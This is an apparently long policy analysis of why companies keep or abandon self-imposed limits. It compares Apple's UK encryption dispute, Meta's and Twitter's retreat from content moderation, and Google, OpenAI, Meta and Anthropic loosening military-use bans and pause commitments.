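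The notice required Apple to remove such protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide the data under a warrant, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. It also applied to users outside Britain. According to EFF (2025), a digital rights group, Apple could either build a backdoor, a deliberate way around the encryption, or withdraw the feature from Britain. Apple withdrew it in February 2025. New British users can no longer turn it on, but those who already had it have kept it for now.

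American politicians of both parties objected. Trump, by then president, compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, jointly asked the British tribunal hearing Apple's challenge for more openness. They complained that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

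Trump had called for a boycott of Apple in 2016 and was now taking its side, but the earlier demand had come from American investigators and this one came from a foreign government that wanted Americans' data. In September 2025 Britain issued a new notice, which Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (2026) describes as limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. This suggests that the administration had been defending American users more than encryption.

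Apple brought a second legal challenge in July 2026. On November 19 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled that the government could not keep the notice's existence secret. The judges found that confirming it would not damage national security, because anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

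### The case for access, and where companies gave way

Law enforcement's argument has changed little in thirty years. In 1992 the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". After the November 2026 ruling a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The Pentagon argues much the same about who should decide how the military uses AI.

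Encryption did not seem to hinder investigators much at first. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, in which police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and recovered the evidence in all six. Those figures cover only intercepted communications, not locked phones or stored data, and they predate the routine use of strong encryption on consumer devices. Baker said in 2021 that society was only beginning to feel the effects of criminals and terrorists using mass-market encryption that nobody can break. A backdoor also creates a risk that thieves or hostile governments will find it. The disagreement is partly about how likely that is and partly about whether a judge's approval should be enough to justify the risk.

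Companies have also given governments more access than their public stands suggest. Apple encrypts iCloud backups by default but keeps the keys, so it can read the backups and hand them over under a warrant. It gave the FBI Farook's backups this way, though the last was made weeks before the attack. Apple also has an ordinary commercial reason to keep the keys, since they let it help customers who lock themselves out. Even with Advanced Data Protection, Apple keeps the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). In mainland China, a local company operates iCloud and stores users' data inside the country.

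The NSA also found ways to weaken encryption without a public fight. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial products. The New York Times reported that the agency had engineered a weakness into a standard method for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. RSA, whose chief executive had campaigned against key escrow, used that method by default in one of its software toolkits. Whether or not RSA knew of the weakness, the toolkit still offered customers encryption, but that encryption might no longer keep the NSA out.

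### What kept the encryption in place

The best evidence that technical limits are durable comes from comparing two groups of British Apple users who live under the same law and government. Those who hadn't turned on Advanced Data Protection by February 2025 lost the chance to do so almost at once, because Apple only had to stop offering it. Those who had turned it on still have it. Their devices hold the keys, so Apple has told them they will have to switch the setting off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. As of November 19, 2026, it had set no deadline. Apple may be waiting for the tribunal, but it can wait only because it needs these users' cooperation to reverse the limit.

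Building a limit into a product therefore isn't enough to make it last. AT&T gave up a technical limit in 1993 when it had hardly begun selling the device. A limit becomes hard to reverse once people have the product and reversal means rebuilding it or asking them to give something up, which is what Patashnik's work on durable reforms would predict. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Jarvis and Martin discuss, calls it "technological unilateralism" when a company redesigns its product so that it can no longer help the government. In 2016 this meant that the FBI had to ask a court to make Apple's engineers create something new. A customer who wants a contractual limit removed asks only for the withdrawal of a promise. (OpenAI's decision to offer the Pentagon its models only through the cloud was an attempt to get some of the protection of a technical limit.)

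Competition also helped the limit survive. In the 1990s, a company that accepted escrow risked losing foreign customers to a rival with stricter protection, whereas an AI company that refuses a military use may lose the contract to a rival with looser terms. The incentives differed because most customers for encryption wanted the limit, and the government could not buy enough telephones to outweigh them. AT&T was the only company that brought a full Clipper product to market. It is less clear how much Apple has since benefited from rivals adopting similar protection. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* reports that one competitor, WhatsApp, applied to intervene on Apple's side in the British case. Apple had already withdrawn the feature in Britain by then.

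The lack of a party label is the hardest explanation to test, because encryption never acquired one in the United States, so there is no partisan period to compare. Britain shows that a limit can give way without a label. The Labour government that took office in 1997 declined to support key escrow, and another Labour government served the notice on Apple in 2025, so party does not explain the change. In the United States, the lack of a label probably helped by letting civil libertarians and business-minded members of Congress campaign together. It may also have made retreat easier. When the Clinton administration relaxed the export rules, it was giving way to an industry it courted and to critics in both parties, so it could change course without handing its opponents a victory.

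## Content moderation: rules that became partisan and were withdrawn, 2016 to 2026

Encryption never became a partisan issue in the United States, but social media companies' rules on misinformation and hate speech did, and Twitter and Meta have since withdrawn many of them. Content moderation means deciding what users may post and removing, labelling or hiding what breaks the rules. A platform enforces its rules with its own software and staff, rather than relying on a customer's promise as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. A platform such as Meta can also stop enforcing a rule by switching off a filter itself, whereas Apple needs its British users to switch off their own encryption.

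### How the rules became a party issue

During the 2016 presidential campaign, false stories spread widely on Facebook, and Russian operatives posed there as Americans. In December 2016 the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began working with outside fact-checking organisations. Meta's algorithms, its users or the fact-checkers picked out doubtful claims to check, according to the study *Community Notes* (2025). The company then labelled posts that the fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people. Some conservatives already distrusted the company, because in May 2016 a former contractor had told the website Gizmodo that colleagues kept conservative news out of Facebook's list of trending topics.

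Medical misinformation was once a less political subject, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek notes in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, but COVID-19 made it more political. By October 2020 platforms were labelling and even deleting politicians' claims, including a post in which Trump called COVID-19 "less lethal" than flu, according to Kreps and Kriner's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020). That month Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, and Facebook limited the story's reach while it waited for a fact-check. Facebook's limit lasted only a few hours but became "a Republican cause célèbre", according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

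On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. Facebook suspended his account on January 7, and Twitter banned him permanently on January 8. Republicans with no view on misinformation policy now had a simple cue, since two companies had used their rules to suspend or ban the Republican leader. Leading Democrats generally supported moderation, so the parties were visibly divided. Druckman and colleagues found that party cues work under that condition.

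### The states, Congress and the Supreme Court

Florida and Texas, both under Republican control, passed laws in 2021 to override the companies' rules. Florida's law allowed fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. The Texas law barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed, which gave companies a strong defence against such laws.

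In another lawsuit, *Murthy v. Missouri*, the states of Missouri and Louisiana and five social media users argued that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. One of the five was Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed lockdowns. Trump later chose him to run the National Institutes of Health. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of the order.

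The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 2024, by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It held that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because they could not trace the restrictions on their posts to particular officials. The platforms had begun moderating similar posts before much of their contact with officials, and they often used their own judgment afterwards. The three dissenters thought at least one plaintiff had shown that White House pressure affected how Facebook treated her.

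Even with internal emails in evidence, the justices disagreed about whether political pressure or the companies' own policies had caused the restrictions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed them partly to each in an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed the platforms' correspondence with the government. Zuckerberg wrote that Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID-19 posts and that he regretted not objecting more openly, but that the decisions had been Meta's own. Meta also stopped limiting the reach of posts awaiting a fact-check, which Platformer regards as the first step towards ending Meta's misinformation work.

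### Were the rules biased, or simply wrong?

Conservatives were right that platforms punished them more often. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh's team published in Nature. They sampled 9,000 users from a pool of 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

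The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To measure quality, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was similar.

A neutral rule can therefore produce unequal sanctions. Suppose a platform suspends one in ten of the users who repeatedly share false stories, whatever their politics. If 40 percent of one party's supporters repeatedly share such stories and 10 percent of the other's do, the platform will suspend 4 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second. So unequal suspensions are poor evidence of bias, though Mosleh's team did not rule bias out. Their figures don't show why Twitter suspended each account. In January 2021 it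 removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, so rules on misinformation may explain only part of the gap.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, discussed the objection that somebody has to define misinformation. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids relying on fact-checkers for this by using Community Notes, the corrections that users write on posts on X, formerly Twitter. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The study found that the notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Meta has since adopted the same kind of system, which may leave it with the imbalance that conservatives complained about.

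Democrats and Republicans would still disagree about content moderation if they agreed on what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in summer 2021. Each person saw two false headlines, one that suited each party, and read that fact-checkers had found both false. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans, while the probability of calling the removal censorship was 0.29 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans. Some people still believed the headlines, but the gap remained among those who didn't.

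Republicans were equally unwilling to remove false headlines whichever party they helped. Democrats wanted to remove 75 percent of those that helped Republicans but only 64 percent of those that helped their own party. This lends some support to the conservative suspicion that moderation favours Democrats, although the survey covered members of the public, not moderators. Appel and colleagues could not say whether the wider gap between the parties came from deep values or from party cues. They point out that a Democratic congresswoman warned in 2003 that concentrated media ownership could lead to censorship, which suggests that party positions on the subject can change.

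Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that partisans largely agree on which kinds of hate speech to censor but don't know that they agree. A rule can apparently become associated with one party even when both parties' supporters want much the same thing.

The critics' case is stronger when they point to particular mistakes. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made, in effect treating an open scientific question as settled. It stopped because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. Moderators also made mistakes that hurt people the rules were supposed to protect. EFF (2025) cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and welcomed the company's promise to make fewer errors, whatever the political motive.

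Some evidence also suggests that removing falsehoods did little good. In an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users around the 2020 election, Meta and academic researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from half the participants' feeds for three months. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that exposure fell by about 70 percent but that none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed, including belief in false claims and polarisation. However, the change removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and Meta had already introduced 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for everyone. The experiment therefore tested a small increase in moderation on a platform that already had plenty, and is weaker evidence of what happens when a company removes most of its moderation.

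### Twitter changes owner and Meta changes course

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Within about a month he had restored Trump's account, and the company had stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation. He also dismissed much of the staff, including many moderators. Musk had criticised the rules before he bought the company, so no official needed to press him to change them. A change of owner was enough because the rules depended on the views of whoever controlled Twitter.

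Meta changed its moderation rules under the same controlling shareholder. On January 7, 2025, thirteen days before Trump's second inauguration, it announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. It would automatically scan posts only for illegal content and severe violations, and rely on users to report other violations. It would also recommend more political content and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

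The new hate speech rules explicitly permitted some statements, including allegations of "mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence. The rules still forbade slurs, Holocaust denial and blackface, according to Fortune (2025).

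Meta gave several reasons. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech. He also hoped to work with Trump against foreign governments that he believed were pressing American companies to censor more. Fox News was the first to report the announcement, and Singman (2025) wrote there that Meta admitted its practices had "gone too far".

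Outside observers put more weight on politics. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) describes the change as Meta repositioning itself for the new president. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes it to fear of Trump's retribution and frustration with high error rates. In 2024 Trump had written that Zuckerberg would spend life in prison if he did anything illegal to influence the election. When a reporter asked whether Meta's changes were a response to such threats, Trump said, "Probably." Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 suspension.

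Meta gave up its rules only six months after the Supreme Court had strengthened its right to keep them. A right to moderate protects a rule only while the company wants to keep it, and few people with power over Meta had a stake in fact-checking. Fact-checking organisations did have a stake, but they depended on Meta and had little leverage over it. *Community Notes* reports that Meta was one of their two largest sources of income in 2024, and that 30 percent of them expected to reduce their output after its decision.

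Federal pressure continued after the companies had changed course. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against government censorship of Americans, and in February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". Researchers responded with evidence that conservative sources tend to receive more engagement on social media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. Trump's chair of the Federal Communications Commission promised to take on a "censorship cartel" of technology companies. The State Department said it would deny visas to foreigners who had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, but a federal court ruled against it in July 2026 (Masnick, 2026). Some conservatives extended the complaint to "woke" chatbots. A company that wanted to bring back its old rules now had good reason to expect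 trouble from the government.

### What happened after Meta's change

Meta removed 5.8 million items of hate speech from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79 percent. When an Australian royal commission asked for a plausible explanation, Meta's policy director Benjamin Good said, "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He added that the old system was more prone to removing too much, including posts in which Jewish users spoke out against antisemitism.

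Meta says the change worked, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims a cut of more than 75 percent in US enforcement mistakes. But removing 75 percent fewer posts would reduce wrongful removals by 75 percent even if Meta's judgment didn't improve. The share of removals that are mistakes is more informative. Kaplan had put it at 10 to 20 percent, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91 percent on Facebook, which implies that about 9 percent of removals are mistakes. If the two figures are comparable, accuracy improved, but by much less than the 75 percent claim suggests.

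Meta also says that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent in 2025. But its measure counts only content that breaks the current rules, so it no longer includes posts that the new rules permit, however many people see them.

The best-known outside estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic House members, posted in the six months on either side of the change. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Per 10,000 comments, threats rose from about 8 to 14 and targeted hate from 31 to 54, while harassment stayed at 71.

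The rate of threats rose by about two thirds, which is still serious but much smaller than the fourfold increase in the headlines, and the classification was only about 79 percent accurate. However, Meta's decision to recommend more political content probably contributed to the extra comments, and the members of Congress received all of them. The second period also began with a new and divisive administration, and CCDH's comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate the effects of the new rules from those of the changed political climate.

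The ADL, a Jewish civil rights group, analysed 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025, and its chief executive blamed Meta for a spike in abuse. Meta replied that the old rules would also have allowed all but one of the group's examples, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*. If so, those examples are weak evidence of the rewritten rules' effect.

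The CCDH report won some Republican sympathy. Senator John Curtis of Utah called the reported surge in threats "deeply concerning", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Threats against Trump had also more than doubled.

Withdrawing the rules did not end accusations of bias. In October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's left-wing president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his posts to favour his right-wing opponent, whose campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. A week later Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems for these cases, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June,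 and Meta says they make 13 percent fewer errors.

### Which rules Meta kept

Comparing rules within one company holds its owner, finances and political exposure constant. The table shows what Meta did with seven of its rules and services in the United States in January 2025.

| Rule or service | What Meta did | Does US law require it? | Had leading Republicans attacked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on child sexual abuse material | Kept, with automatic scanning | Partly: companies must report what they find | No |
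| Ban on terrorist content | Kept, with automatic scanning | Partly: knowingly supporting terrorist groups is a crime | No |
| Ban on fraud and scams | Kept, with automatic scanning | Very little | No |
| Ban on bullying and harassment | Kept, with less scanning | No | Rarely |
| Ban on Holocaust denial | Kept | No | No |
| Limits on claims about gender and immigration | Loosened | No | Yes |
| Fact-checking | Ended | No | Yes |

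Partisan attack could explain the table well, but so could differences in legality and error rates. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, and software can recognise known images with few errors by matching them against a database. Hate speech is mostly lawful in the United States and depends on context, so a filter can easily mistake someone quoting an insult for someone making one. A company that wanted only to obey the law and make fewer mistakes would have kept scanning for child sexual abuse material and cut back on filtering hate speech, even if no politician had complained.

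Meta cut back its automatic scanning for bullying, which was never much of a partisan issue, along with its scanning for hate speech. This suggests that error rates and cost drove much of the retreat from scanning. Cost alone is a weaker explanation for why Meta ended fact-checking, since the company took in $201 billion in 2025.

Meta rewrote its rules to permit statements it had previously forbidden. Error rates cannot explain that change, because the remedy for wrongly removing permitted posts is better enforcement. Good told the royal commission that the aim was to let people say on Meta's platforms what they "were saying in Congress, on the news". By that account, Meta changed the rules because politicians were contesting the subjects.

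By contrast, Meta kept its ban on Holocaust denial, which is also hateful, lawful in the United States and hard to moderate. The public is divided over removing it too. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a survey experiment with 2,564 people, most of whom preferred removing harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. Appel and colleagues cite a 30 percent partisan gap in that experiment over removing Holocaust denial. Yet no leading Republican had campaigned against the ban. Disagreement between the parties' voters was apparently not enough to endanger a rule without such a campaign by party leaders. Other pressures also favoured keeping the ban, because Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and several other countries and few advertisers want to appear beside it.

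Meta also kept a narrow part of its misinformation policy. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* says that the company still removes falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Meta had used the physical-harm ground against COVID-19 claims, so a rule could survive a partisan fight over how it was applied.

Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, which also helps test whether partisan pressure was the main cause. It renewed contracts with fact-checkers in other countries for 2026, though with less money, according to media reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. If fact-checkers' errors or costs had been the main problem, Meta would have had little reason to start with the country where the complaints came from the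 incoming president's party. The comparison is less clear in Europe, where the law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Meta is also considering Community Notes for other countries, despite the board's "serious doubts" about how well they can deal with harmful misinformation. If Meta ends fact-checking in countries where no party has attacked it and no law protects it, the case for partisan pressure as the main cause will look weaker.

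## Limits dropped without a party fight: Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, 2018 to early 2026

AI companies have also weakened limits that neither American party was campaigning against. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta exempted US defence agencies from its own ban that November. Google deleted a pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and a year later Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. These cases give some idea of how competition, money and changing views of national security can weaken a limit that isn't associated with either party. They aren't entirely free of politics, since Google and Anthropic acted during Trump's second term.

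### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled images to identify objects such as vehicles in new footage, and analysts checked what it flagged. Google, which supplied some of the technology, described this use as non-offensive. But identifying an object in drone footage can also be an early step towards attacking it, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the system as part of the military's "targeting workflows".

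In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. They also wanted Google to adopt a policy of never building technology for war. Kelleher reports that dozens of employees then resigned, while Nolan says "several" did. In early June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

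In the principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance technologies that violated "internationally accepted norms"
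- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The principles fell short of what the petition had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles may not even have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to label video.

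Giving up Maven cost Google little. Gizmodo reported at the time that the contract was worth at least $15 million and that the budget might grow to $250 million. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2 percent of the $111 billion or so that Google's parent company took in during 2017. Skilled AI engineers were scarce and would have been harder to replace than the revenue. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. However, it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much.

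The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system. The protesters kept Google out of drone warfare for several years but did very little to stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets.

### Why Google deleted the exclusions

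Google returned to large-scale defence work before it changed its principles. In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list of exclusions. It replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

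In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, explained the change. They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They noted that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks for developing AI safely. They also wrote that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

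Only the argument about competition between countries explains why Google dropped the weapons exclusion. If Google's leaders had come to believe that democracies needed better military AI than their rivals, they had a reason to regard the promise not to build weapons as a mistake. The other arguments don't explain the change, because a company can sell a general-purpose product and still forbid some uses, and a framework for managing risk does not replace a promise not to build weapons.

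Google kept part of the 2018 list in a weaker form. It still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights. But international law permits most weapons, so the promise to respect it is a poor replacement for the weapons exclusion. The Pentagon later proposed a similar rewording to Anthropic.

Google may have dropped its weapons pledge to please the new administration, since it acted two weeks after Trump's inauguration and four weeks after Meta had rewritten its moderation rules. Trump had attacked Google in 2019 over its work in China, and conservatives often accused its search engine of bias. But the pledge was not a regular Republican target. Robert Work, one of the sharpest critics of Google's withdrawal from Maven, had set the project up and had served as deputy defence secretary under both Obama and Trump.

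Google's employees had also lost much of the power that won them the pledge. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. She said layoffs across the industry had also weakened their position. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The employees still had the kind of stake in the pledge that Patashnik thinks makes reforms last, but they no longer had the power to defend it. In April 2026 Google agreed, over their objections, to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks.

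### OpenAI and Meta admit military customers

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It did not announce that it had removed the words "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) brought the change to public attention.

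OpenAI had narrowed the restriction from military work in general to weapons and harm. An army could now use ChatGPT to process procurement orders, for example, which the old wording seemed to rule out. The new wording did not settle whether OpenAI could support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI might now do so as long as it did not help develop the weapon itself. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality.

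OpenAI first said that it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. It then told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. This is a fair criticism of the old wording, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved the problem. Removing the whole category also allowed OpenAI to seek other military work, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

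There is little sign that the government pushed OpenAI to make this change. Joe Biden was president, and two months earlier his deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had said that most commercial AI systems were not yet "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". The Pentagon was an interested customer but had doubts, and OpenAI removed an obstacle to selling to it without any public demand to do so.

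Meta opened its Llama models to the Pentagon without changing its written ban on military use. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta's president of global affairs announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. A report carried by NDTV described this as an exception to the policy, and Meta told Mobile World Live that it was extending the access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The same prohibition appears in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, so the restriction's wording alone does not show the change.

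Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, gave examples of the approved work: Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan military operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. He argued that one country's open models would probably become the global standard, and that democracies would benefit if those models were American rather than Chinese.

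Meta had particular trouble enforcing its limits, because anyone can download Llama's weights and run the model privately. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama 2 into a chatbot for military use. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* notes that Meta's terms prohibited this and that the chatbot did not sound very powerful. But this made the ban hard to defend on national security grounds, since it was likely to restrain American defence contractors and had not stopped the Chinese researchers. A limit that exists only in a contract can therefore lose support because the people it is most needed against ignore it.

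Meta made its announcement the day before the 2024 presidential election, so it could not have been responding to Trump's victory. Anthropic also began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies around then, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Each decision probably made the next one easier, because a company that followed its rivals in selling to the military would attract less criticism than one that went first.

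### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause restricted the company's own behaviour rather than customers' use of Claude. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) grouped precautions into "AI safety levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the protection it needed against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the required precautions. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risks created by other companies would not make its own acceptable.

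Anthropic later weakened that position, again in a footnote. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on February 24, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The table compares what Anthropic promised to do if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough.

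| Situation | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close to a similar model | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All rivals with similar models have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and argue for regulation | No promise to delay |

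Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay apply only to very capable models, and only when it has strong evidence about its competitors. When several companies are close together, the situation in the table's bottom row is the most likely, so Anthropic had made what was once an exception the ordinary case.

Anthropic mainly argues that safety depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses and the others continue, it wrote, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who had doubts about making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

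The existence of competitors is not enough to support this argument. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9 percent, and it falls to about 3.9 percent if one company stops. In this invented example, a pause helps even if nobody else joins. A pause would be useless or harmful only if Anthropic's absence made the remaining companies more dangerous, for example because they no longer benefited from its research or felt pressure to match its standards. That is possible, but a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to believe it.

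Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and a RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Finally, Anthropic cited "an anti-regulatory political climate", which made it less likely that governments would hold every developer to the same standard.

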